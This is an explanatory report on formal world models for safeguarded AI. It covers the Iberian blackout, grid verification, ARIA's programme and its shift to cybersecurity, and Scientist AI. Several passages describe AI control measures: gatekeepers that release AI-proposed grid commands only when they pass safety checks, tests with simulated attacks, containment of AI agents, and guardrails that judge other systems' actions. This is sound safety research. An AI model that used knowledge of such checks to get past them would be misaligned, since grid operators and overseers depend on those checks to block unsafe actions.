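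Plants disconnected too early. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kV, well under the Spanish limit of 435 kV. Red Eléctrica calls such disconnections incorrect. But the voltage can be too high on the plant's side of a transformer even when the grid is within its limits. If an owner has set a transformer to deliver 220 kV when the grid is at 385 kV, it delivers about 239 kV when the grid reaches 418 kV, an overvoltage of almost 9%. A model that covers only the transmission grid would miss this overvoltage.

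Shortly before the collapse, installations smaller than 1 MW, many of them on household roofs, lost about 700 MW of output. Red Eléctrica could not observe them directly and saw only an unexplained rise in demand.

The remaining problem, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), was that studies of cascading failures normally follow overloaded lines, while this cascade spread through rising voltage. Dynamic simulation can reproduce it, but only if engineers already know the right models and the sequence of events, and each combination of event, relay setting and operating point needs its own run. Bialek similarly blames overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability. Planners had the right equations for reactive power, but they used them with the wrong assumptions and did not ask whether rising voltage could spread a failure.

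UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. This contradicts the popular explanation that low inertia caused the blackout.

Two accounts of the blackout come from interested parties. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid, blames the power plants. The American research institute EPRI is more critical of how the grid was run, but Iberdrola and Endesa, which own many of those plants, paid for its work. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts the damping during the oscillations close to zero, while Red Eléctrica puts it at 5%. ENTSO-E's panel deserves more weight than either because its leaders came from operators in Austria and Hungary that the blackout did not affect.

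EPRI also notes that no public report documents which decision tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. Such tools typically rerun every five or ten minutes, but operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Red Eléctrica asked for another gas plant too late, because the one it chose needed 90 minutes to start. A gatekeeper that predicted ten minutes ahead would have had few good options left. A better planning model could have helped more if operators had used it the day before.

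### Would a cautious model have prevented it?

With a formal model, the planner could state the assumption about compliance explicitly and then relax it. Suppose the planner needs to absorb 1,000 Mvar and each plant is supposed to absorb 100. If all the plants comply, ten are enough. If each plant may absorb anything from 60 to 100 Mvar, ten guarantee only 600, and the planner needs 17 to guarantee 1,000. As with the reserve on the invented grid, the planner can then weigh using the seven extra plants against finding out how the plants really behave.

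The Spanish committee's finding makes this harder. If any plant might add 20 Mvar of reactive power instead of absorbing some, a sound model can't guarantee any absorption, and each extra plant the planner pays to run makes the worst case 20 Mvar worse. The only remedies are to test the plants, penalise those that fail, or install equipment that the operator controls. A sound model is useful here because it shows that the planner can't rely on the plants. But an engineer could have found the same thing by comparing last month's meter readings with the targets.

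The official responses are mostly of this practical kind. ENTSO-E recommends improving voltage control, protection settings, and the modelling and monitoring of oscillations. Red Eléctrica asked for more visibility of the grid. Strategic Energy (2025) reports a statement by industry associations that renewable plants were not legally allowed to help control voltage at the time. Spain changed that rule, Operational Procedure 7.4, in June 2025.

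Exact interfaces would probably have helped most at Odessa, where the faults were in models supplied by hundreds of separate owners. A grid operator could reject any plant model that omitted the plant's disconnection thresholds, its control mode or the voltage range over which the model had been tested. The operator could then trace a predicted blackout to what a particular plant's owner had declared. In all three cases, though, somebody still had to measure the equipment on site.

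### What formal analysis can prove about a grid

The enclosures that Tucker used for the Lorenz attractor also work on grids. Matthias Althoff's *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems Using Reachable Sets* (2014) describes how to enclose every state a grid could reach after a fault, for a range of starting conditions. At each short time step, the method replaces the grid's nonlinear equations with linear ones, bounds the error this causes, and widens the enclosure to include it. If the enclosure shrinks back to normal operation, the grid recovers from every starting condition in the range.

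The analyst can also treat each generator separately, using a bounded range for the rest of the grid's effect on it. This has the same advantage and drawback as splitting the grid into parts in the earlier box calculation.

Althoff demonstrated the method on standard test grids of 14 and 30 buses. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026) estimates that a mid-sized utility has about 1,000 buses and a large transmission operator about 10,000. Formal analysis of grid dynamics is therefore far from covering a country's grid.

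Researchers have extended proofs about neural networks to larger grids. Operators repeatedly solve a problem called optimal power flow, which is to find the cheapest way to run the generators without overloading anything. A trained neural network can approximate the answer much faster, but some of its answers may break a limit. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Andreas Venzke and colleagues showed how to find the worst violation over a whole range of demand.

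Their method relies on the fact that many networks use a simple unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network sets a generator's output *g* from the demand *d*, for *d* between 50 and 110 MW:

*g* = 0.9 ReLU(*d*) + 0.3 ReLU(*d* − 80)

Below 80 MW, the second unit is off and *g* is 0.9*d*, so *g* never exceeds 72 MW. Above 80 MW, *g* is 1.2*d* − 24, which reaches 108 MW when demand is 110 MW. If the generator's limit is 100 MW, the worst violation is 8 MW. Someone who tested the network only up to a demand of 103 MW would have found no violation.

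A larger network has many more combinations of on and off units, up to 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 units, but an optimisation program can rule out most of them without checking each one. Venzke and colleagues obtained guarantees on grids of up to 300 buses, and Rahul Nellikkath and colleagues have since proposed a faster algorithm for larger grids (*Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow*, 2024).

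Much of the early progress used DC power flow because its linear equations suit this kind of proof, but this limits what the proof guarantees. On 28 April 2025, a proof that no line would overload could have been correct even as the voltage climbed. To cover the actual danger, the proof would have had to include AC equations, the reactive-power behaviour of each plant, and realistic disconnection settings.

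The proofs are also useful in fewer cases than the models. A planner who solves optimal power flow with conventional software already gets an answer that respects the limits in the equations. A proof becomes valuable when the planner replaces that software with a neural network for speed, or needs to convince someone else that the neural network is safe to use.

### Tools that leave the decision to people

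Some operators already use AI without safety proofs. GridOptions helps engineers at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, relieve congested lines by changing how substations connect them. In the N-1 example, opening a switch might send some power along a different route and save the operator from paying a plant to reduce its output. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool that a transmission operator has deployed in its control room.

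GridOptions searches for several good solutions that differ from one another, gives engineers evidence for and against each, and leaves the choice to them. This avoids making engineers accept or reject a single recommendation, a situation in which people tend to trust the machine too much or ignore it. One of the framework's authors works at TenneT, and the paper does not report how much money the tool saves or how often engineers take its suggestions. Even so, an operator has put the tool into a control room, and no proof-based system described here has got that far.

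In 2026, researchers also tried using language models as interfaces to grid simulators. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a cautious design for control rooms, in which the language model interprets the operator's request, chooses a software tool and explains the result. Conventional software does every calculation and sends the numbers directly to the operator, so the language model can't misquote them. A person has to approve any action that would change the grid.

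*TwinGridShield* (2026) is closer to a gatekeeper. It calculates a proposed command's effect on a model of the grid and releases the command only if the result stays within the limits. In 500 simulated attacks on a 14-bus test grid, the system received 421 unsafe proposals and released none.

That perfect score mainly confirms that the researchers programmed the check correctly, because they used the same DC model to decide which proposals were unsafe and to run the check. They also generated the proposals from a fixed probability distribution instead of a working language model. They list AC power flow and voltage limits as future work, so the check cannot yet detect an Iberian-style failure. A more revealing test would run the gatekeeper on a slightly wrong model, such as one with a few incorrect disconnection settings, and count the unsafe commands it releases.

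AI systems may also struggle to use the models that already exist. Tsybina and colleagues built an agent from a language model and power-flow software, then gave it planning problems on grids of 100 to 100,000 buses. They tried one language model from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, and graded the problems from 1 to 6 by how many operations each required:

| Problem | 100 buses | 1,000 buses | 10,000 buses or more |
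|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: find every bus that could serve a new 100 MW customer | OpenAI 10/10, DeepSeek 5/10 | OpenAI 10/10, DeepSeek 5/10 | No results |
| Level 2: check reactive power for a new generator at each bus | Both 10/10 | Both 10/10 | No results |
| Levels 3 to 6: contingencies, reserves and remedies | No results | No results | No results |

Level 3 was an N-1 check around a single bus, which conventional software does routinely. The agent running OpenAI's model used up to 100,000 tokens on it, mostly to work out what counted as a contingency, and never ran a case. In the failed Level 1 attempts, DeepSeek's model left out part of the customer's demand. It detected the mistake and tried again, but the software treated the second question as the same as the first and returned the stored answer.

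Most of these faults can be fixed. The failures on large grids came from inefficient code and from descriptions too long for the language model to read, and a later version of the software could answer the two easiest problems on 10,000 buses. More capable language models may also do better. But the stored answer shows that software can give the wrong result even when its power-flow equations are right, which matters to anyone who hopes to combine AI with formal models. Even when the solver's answers were correct, the agents sometimes picked the wrong numbers from them or drew the wrong conclusion.

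### Linking power, water and telephones

The strongest reason to build new infrastructure models may be to show how different companies' networks affect each other, which no company's existing model covers. Britain tried this with the Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo), which began in 2021. It combined data from Anglian Water, the telecoms company BT and the electricity distributor UK Power Networks to show how the effects of flooding could spread from one network to another in the east of England.

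Each company could already work out which of its own sites would flood. By connecting the networks, CReDo revealed sites that would stay dry but stop working because they depend on another company's flooded site. For example, a water pump may need electricity from a flooded substation. The substation's engineers may need a telephone exchange to control it remotely, and that exchange needs electricity too.

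An invented example shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a flood would reach one substation and two water pumps, and the substation supplies four other pumps and two telephone exchanges, all on dry ground. The water company's own map would show only two pumps at risk, so the company might spend its money on a flood barrier for one of them. The joined model would show nine sites at risk. A barrier at the substation would protect seven of them, including four pumps, so the water company might do better to help pay for that one.

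The joined model also needs details that neither company's flood map contains. Telephone exchanges often have batteries, for example, so an exchange might survive a two-hour power cut and fail in an eight-hour one. The team asked engineers to judge how likely different sites were to fail at different depths of water, because records of such failures are rare. Those judgements could naturally be expressed as ranges instead of single probabilities. If a substation's chance of failure in a given flood is anywhere from 10% to 60%, the same range applies to the six sites that depend on it, and all six may fail together.

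CReDo is closer to a useful formal world model than most grid software because it connects systems owned by different companies and supports a planning decision. But it does this with a shared data structure and conventional simulation, and its demonstration did not measure whether the companies spent money better afterwards. An exact language might have made the connections cheaper to build and maintain.

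A safety proof would not have solved CReDo's problem of controlling access to its data. A map of the sites whose loss would disable three essential services would also show an attacker what to target. The companies therefore needed legal agreements on who could use the data and for what, and a secure platform on which to combine it. The public version of CReDo uses made-up sites in a made-up town.

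## What the funded programmes have delivered

CReDo's builders wanted a planning tool and had no interest in proofs about AI. ARIA did want the proofs, and it paid teams in energy, medicine supply and other fields to find out what models those proofs would need. Its programme is the most direct evidence about the kind of world model that guaranteed-safe AI needs, although ARIA changed its plans before anyone could test most of the models in practice.

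### The claim that the first phase set out to refute

In August 2024, Dalrymple offered £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects. He hoped they would help refute the claim that AI with safety guarantees has no more economic value than ordinary AI. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA chose nine teams. If ARIA spent the whole sum, each team received an average of £600,000.

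The projects were to last 12 to 15 months and finish by the end of March 2026. Each team would interview possible customers, write down what those customers needed, find data or a simulator, and work out how to score a controller. It would also prepare test problems, from simple to complex, which ARIA planned to use as benchmarks for the whole programme. The teams would write their models by hand or borrow existing ones. AI tools for building models would come in a second phase, in which two to four full-time teams would share a little over £8 million. Dalrymple's most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using such a system in its daily work by 2028.

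Refuting the claim would require comparing a system that has a guarantee with a mainstream one that doesn't. Suppose a mainstream AI system could save a warehouse £5 million a year, but the owner won't switch it on because nobody can rule out a disastrous mistake. If the owner does use a guaranteed system that saves only £3 million, the guarantee has added £3 million a year. But that wouldn't show that the world model was useful by itself, because the owner relied on the proof. For the model to be useful without proofs, the owner would have to find it convincing enough to use without one.

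The first phase also couldn't test ARIA's new modelling language, because it didn't exist yet. In the June 2025 call for a machine-learning partner, Dalrymple scheduled the full definition of the language for September 2026 and the finished software for a year later. The application teams were due to finish long before either date, so they used established methods such as Petri nets.

### Drug supply chains

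SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) has the fullest public record of the nine projects. HASH, a start-up that sells a platform for combining company data, leads the project and announced it in April 2025 as a joint effort with Oxford's computer science department (*Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains*, 2025). That month, *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) described early findings from more than 35 interviews. By the end of the year, the team had done over a hundred interviews with more than 80 people at over 40 companies, according to HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*.

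The interviews suggest that much of the information a world model would need isn't recorded in any database. Planners keep the rules for difficult decisions in their heads and negotiate them in meetings. They also correct their planning software by hand, for instance when the COVID years have distorted a forecast or a new tariff isn't in the system yet. Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, said in an interview for ARIA's *HASH* (2026) that a process people describe as ten steps may really have 50 steps, 20 branches and several procedures for escalating problems.

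Some interviewees said that when they can't see the reasoning behind an AI recommendation, they often repeat the whole analysis by hand, even if the system rarely makes mistakes, so the AI adds work instead of saving it. This supports Ammann's argument for readable models better than anything in her thesis does, because the complaint is about lost time, not proofs. However, HASH sells software meant to solve this problem, so independent confirmation would be useful.

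The team turned its library of supply-chain processes into mathematical models and described six possible uses:

- keeping temperature-sensitive medicines within their limits in transit
- setting up full-scale production of a new medicine
- spotting suppliers whose quality is slipping
- scheduling production
- planning factory capacity 5 to 10 years ahead
- responding to sudden shortages

Capacity planning is the closest of these to a use without proofs. HASH accepts that a model can only estimate probabilities under stated assumptions over such a long period, but still expects planners to benefit from testing a proposed network of factories against thousands of combinations of demand and supply.

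The financial benefits are much less certain, because SAILS hasn't measured them. HASH takes its figures from consultancies. One is a 10% improvement in yield from studying a factory's best past batches, which manufacturers can already do without a formal world model. Another is the €4 billion that Europe loses each year on vaccines spoiled or wasted in the cold chain. Nobody knows how much of that loss a better model would prevent. Preventing 5% would save €200 million a year, but no pilot has reported a percentage.

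### Which steps need a world model

HASH sets out six steps that lead a company towards automated decisions, and says the preparatory ones are worth taking for their own sake. The first column of the table follows HASH's list, and the other two give a rough judgement of what each step requires.

| Step | Needs a world model? | Needs a safety proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the company's data together | No | No |
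| Write down how people make decisions | Helpful | No |
| Monitor what is happening | No | No |
| Predict problems and generate scenarios | Usually | No |
| Recommend actions after simulating their effects | Yes | No |
| Act automatically | Yes | Yes, under ARIA's approach |

Five of the six steps would still be possible without the proofs, but a company could take the first and third with ordinary software, and HASH was already selling a platform for combining data before ARIA funded it. The world model contributes mostly to the fourth and fifth steps, which also depend most on good data. HASH names access to data as the most consistent obstacle to its pilots. Suppliers may refuse to share their data, and some factory machines store readings only locally.

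HASH got around this by generating synthetic data, which let it build and demonstrate prototypes without a company's records. Synthetic data is a sensible way to start, but it doesn't test the model much, because the people who invent the data may make the same wrong assumptions as the people who write the model. HASH acknowledges that it still needs real data to check that a product suits a particular customer.

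### A delayed vaccine shipment

On a website run by the research lab Ink & Switch, Vilkinsons explains how HASH models a supply chain as a Petri net. Each place in the net is a condition such as "on the lorry", "in cold storage" or "in quarantine", and each token is a batch of medicine. HASH uses an extended kind of net in which tokens also carry quantities that change continuously and partly at random, such as temperature, so the model can track both where a vaccine is and how warm it has become.

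Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch is at 5°C and must stay below 8°C. The lorry's cooling unit is failing, and the batch is warming by somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 degrees an hour. The driver can continue to the hospital, 8 hours away, or stop at a cold store 4 hours away:

| Choice | Temperature on arrival |
|---|---|
| Continue to the hospital | 6.6 to 9.0°C |
| Stop at the cold store | 5.8 to 7.0°C |

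The cold store is safe over the whole range, so the planner can choose it without a proof certificate or HASH's software. The model becomes more useful as shipments start to interfere with each other. If two lorries are heading for a store with room for one batch, each decision is safe alone, but one batch will spoil outside. Twenty shipments with three options each give about 3.5 billion possible plans. Software that analyses the net can look for combinations that break a rule, which planners checking one lorry at a time would miss.

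HASH has released Petrinaut, its tool for building these nets, as an open-source library, and says it now runs inside the company's commercial platform. This kind of net predates the programme, since Vilkinsons cites a 2010 result on how much it can represent. He also says that such nets can describe almost any physical system under computer control, but the Lorenz and DNA examples suggest that far fewer systems can be analysed exhaustively. Planners of a large supply chain will probably use Petrinaut mostly for simulation.

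### The other application teams

Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster at Oxford led SAGEflex, a project on electricity use that households can shift from one hour to another. Britain expects to add millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to its grid, too many for one central computer to schedule. The researchers wanted to train a separate AI agent for each device to make local decisions that also suited the whole grid. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, the project ran from February 2025 to May 2026 and aimed to produce a set of test problems, a software platform for comparing such agents, and a version of the platform that would work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

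Morstyn said that operators won't adopt these agents because nobody can guarantee their safety. If he is right, operators would not adopt SAGEflex's intended product without the proofs. The test problems would still be useful, because researchers who train agents for the grid need a common way to compare them. But a good simulator might be enough for that, and it would not have to be formal.

A second Oxford project applied PRISM, the program used to find the fault in the DNA circuit, to AI systems that manage business processes. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker planned to describe these processes as probabilistic models, check the AI's decisions against safety benchmarks, and try the method with companies.

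| | SAILS | SAGEflex | Business processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Interviews with over 80 people | Safety specifications planned | Safety benchmarks planned |
| Models | Process library and Petri nets | Test problems planned | Probabilistic process models planned |
| Software | Petrinaut, with pilots at companies | Comparison platform planned | Checking workflow planned |
| Operational use | None reported | None reported | None reported |

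The other projects included SAINTES, an energy project at the University of Exeter, and work on radio networks, biopharmaceutical manufacturing and ageing infrastructure. Energy-saving software for radio networks existed before ARIA's funding began. In 2023, the company Net AI demonstrated a program that forecasts phone traffic at each base station and switches off unneeded transmitters. Its partner, VMware, said the program halved the network's energy use. The demonstration used simulated data, and VMware had a product to promote, but a formal world model would still get credit only for what it added to such software, such as finding combinations of switched-off transmitters that leave a street without coverage.

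Nobody has reported running a mainstream AI system and a safeguarded one on the same task and measuring which was worth more. Without that comparison, these outputs don't refute the claim about economic value.

### How the plan changed

ARIA had planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to one British non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. The winner also had to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere. Applications closed on 1 October 2025. Dalrymple told ARIA that he now thought it more likely than not that no team would win, because general AI systems were improving so quickly. When he said this to a colleague, ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should stop. In November, ARIA announced that it would not award the grant, and it moved the money into the modelling and verification toolkit.

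Under the June 2025 plan, the winner would have taken over maintenance of the toolkit in the autumn of 2027. Now there is no winner, and Ammann lists who will maintain the software among the questions she hasn't settled. The National Academies found that digital twins suffer from the same lack of maintenance. A hospital or grid operator would be unwise to put its models into a language that might have no maintainers within two years.

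ARIA then dropped the second phase of physical applications in the first months of 2026. It let the existing projects finish as scheduled and said that it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress. Ammann's new thesis and a call for cybersecurity projects followed in May. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks the results. ARIA has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

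That is more than the £13.8 million ARIA had set aside for both phases of physical applications. On 4 September 2026, ARIA also opened a rolling call for more cybersecurity work, in which teams build software in eight-week sprints and a specialist team tries to break it. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists this call at £20 million, but ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through it, so it may spend less.

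### Failure or a change of priorities

These changes could mean that ARIA quietly moved on from the physical models because they had failed to show any value, or that it still believed in them but thought cybersecurity was more urgent.

The timing supports the second reading, because ARIA cancelled the next phase while the first was still under way and so can't have been responding to the final results. Its stated reason also has little to do with supply chains or grids. ARIA meant the physical applications to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI, in which the public would get narrow, verified products instead of direct access to the most capable systems. By 2026, companies had released those systems anyway. Ammann adds that countries have become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time, so she now concentrates on helping society withstand attacks.

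Dalrymple gave two more reasons for choosing software. Researchers find out much sooner whether software works than whether a power station does, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly. AI also makes cyberattacks easier, including on the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect such connections.

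Some evidence supports the less flattering reading. ARIA has mentioned no grid operator eager to pay for a safeguarded controller, and such a customer would have given it a strong reason to fund at least one project in the second phase. Its offer to extend only a few projects suggests that it didn't consider most of them exceptional. Funders also rarely announce that something they paid for has disappointed them.

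SAILS is a partial exception. In June 2026, after the planned end of the first phase, HASH was still running pilots with companies. Vilkinsons describes the pilots as part of the programme's applications work, so ARIA has probably extended the project. He told ARIA that the aim for the next year was to move from technical foundations to real-world use, which implies that the pilots had not yet reached real-world use.

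The urgency of cybersecurity better explains the change of course, but that explanation gives little support to the hope that the models are valuable without the proofs. When the original safety argument weakened, ARIA could have kept paying for models of grids and supply chains on the grounds that planners might want them anyway, but it didn't. It had a limited budget and a better use for the money, and a funder with a different purpose could reasonably have decided otherwise. Still, ARIA knew these projects better than any outsider did, and it judged their value without the proofs to be lower than that of a verified firewall.

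### What the cybersecurity projects can test

In 2024, Dalrymple deliberately kept verified software out of the applications phase because he thought AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, whereas ARIA exists to change people's minds about what is possible. He also pointed out that in such work the world model is implicit in the logic of the specification.

The firewall is an example of what he meant. Its specification might require that no packet reaches a water pump's controller unless it carries a valid signature. To prove this, a team needs an exact description of packets, signatures and the processor that runs the code. It doesn't need to know how water flows through the pipes or what happens to a town when the pump stops. The proof would be a great help to the water company's security staff but wouldn't help its planners decide where to build a reservoir.

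As with HACMS, even a great success would provide little evidence about models of physical systems, though it could make them easier to build later. Ammann wants the toolkit to record every change to a model, check new proofs quickly and let many AI agents work on copies at the same time. If the security teams use these features every day, they should find many of the faults before epidemiologists start using the toolkit. Because firewalls don't require these capabilities, the security work won't test how the toolkit represents uncertain infection rates or connects a model of a hospital to a model of a power grid.

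Some of the theory that physical models would need is unfinished. ARIA lists 15 of its 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. The active ones include work on Petri nets and on simplifying a model at several scales. ARIA wants the results combined into a single definition, which will be hard for researchers who come from several branches of mathematics and computer science.

### Scientific modelling as a later goal

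Ammann's May 2026 thesis keeps scientific modelling as a goal for when the tools are better. She lists epidemiology, climate and clinical trial design as possible uses, and puts grid modelling and transmission line planning under a separate heading for decision support. In the scientific fields, the software might check models for consistency instead of correctness.

Checking whether estimates are consistent can narrow them or reveal errors. Suppose hospital deaths imply that between 40,000 and 60,000 people are infected, and a random survey implies between 50,000 and 90,000. If both ranges are right, the true number lies between 50,000 and 60,000. If the survey had implied 70,000 to 90,000 instead, the ranges would not overlap, so at least one would be wrong. The software couldn't identify which, but it could list every assumption that led to the contradiction, and an epidemiologist could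 check those first.

A consistency check can't find a mistake that all the analyses share. If the analyses of the deaths and the survey both relied on the same wrong estimate of how long infections last, their ranges might overlap perfectly and still miss the true number. Consistency therefore can't replace validation, but it is a much more realistic target than a proof of safety, and it would be useful even without one.

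ARIA may not have time to pursue it. The revised applications area covers only cybersecurity, and Ammann has not decided whether to invite proposals in other fields in 2027. Applications for the first phase closed on 2 October 2024. SAGEflex started nearly five months later and lasted 15 months. If a new call closed at the end of January 2027 and moved at the same speed, its projects would start around the end of June, leaving six months before the programme ends. That might be long enough to rebuild an existing epidemic model in the new language, but not to find out whether a health ministry makes better decisions with it.

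Outsiders could still take up the work after the programme ends, because the toolkit is open source. But the application teams own their models under the 2024 terms, and ARIA asked only for permission to use their data in its own research. Another company that wants to build on a supply-chain model may have to buy it or start from scratch, so outsiders could reuse the models less than the tools.

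### Scientist AI and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, has a different plan that gives science a larger role from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world and answer questions about it but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to carry out the plan.

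Bengio and his colleagues describe three uses for Scientist AI. It could speed up scientific research, serve as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's action would be harmful, and help people study how to build more advanced AI safely. Only the guardrail resembles ARIA's gatekeeper. The research use doesn't depend on a safety proof about another system, so it would be largely unaffected if such proofs never scaled.

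The epidemic example shows how this might help. Models A and B fitted the past cases equally well but made different predictions about whether a new policy would end the epidemic. An ordinary forecaster might choose one model and sound certain, but a Scientist AI should keep both. If it considered them equally likely, it would put the chance of continued growth at 50%, and it could identify a measurement that would show which was right, namely how long patients stay infectious. A doctor could act on that advice without a proof.

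The Scientist AI plan gives up some of what makes ARIA's models attractive. Experts are supposed to be able to read and correct ARIA's world model, while a Scientist AI would learn its theories and use a neural network to estimate their probabilities. People might be able to read those theories, but they can't easily check whether the network has weighed them properly or left out the correct one. Dalrymple and colleagues put this approach at level 2 on the scale from 0 to 5 unless someone adds further checks.

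The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no test of a working Scientist AI on a scientific problem. It shows that some researchers close to guaranteed-safe AI think a world model would be worth having for science alone, but it doesn't show that they are right. A discovery made with such a system would be the obvious evidence, but only if general-purpose AI systems had missed it or got it wrong through overconfidence, because scientists can already ask those systems to suggest theories and design experiments.
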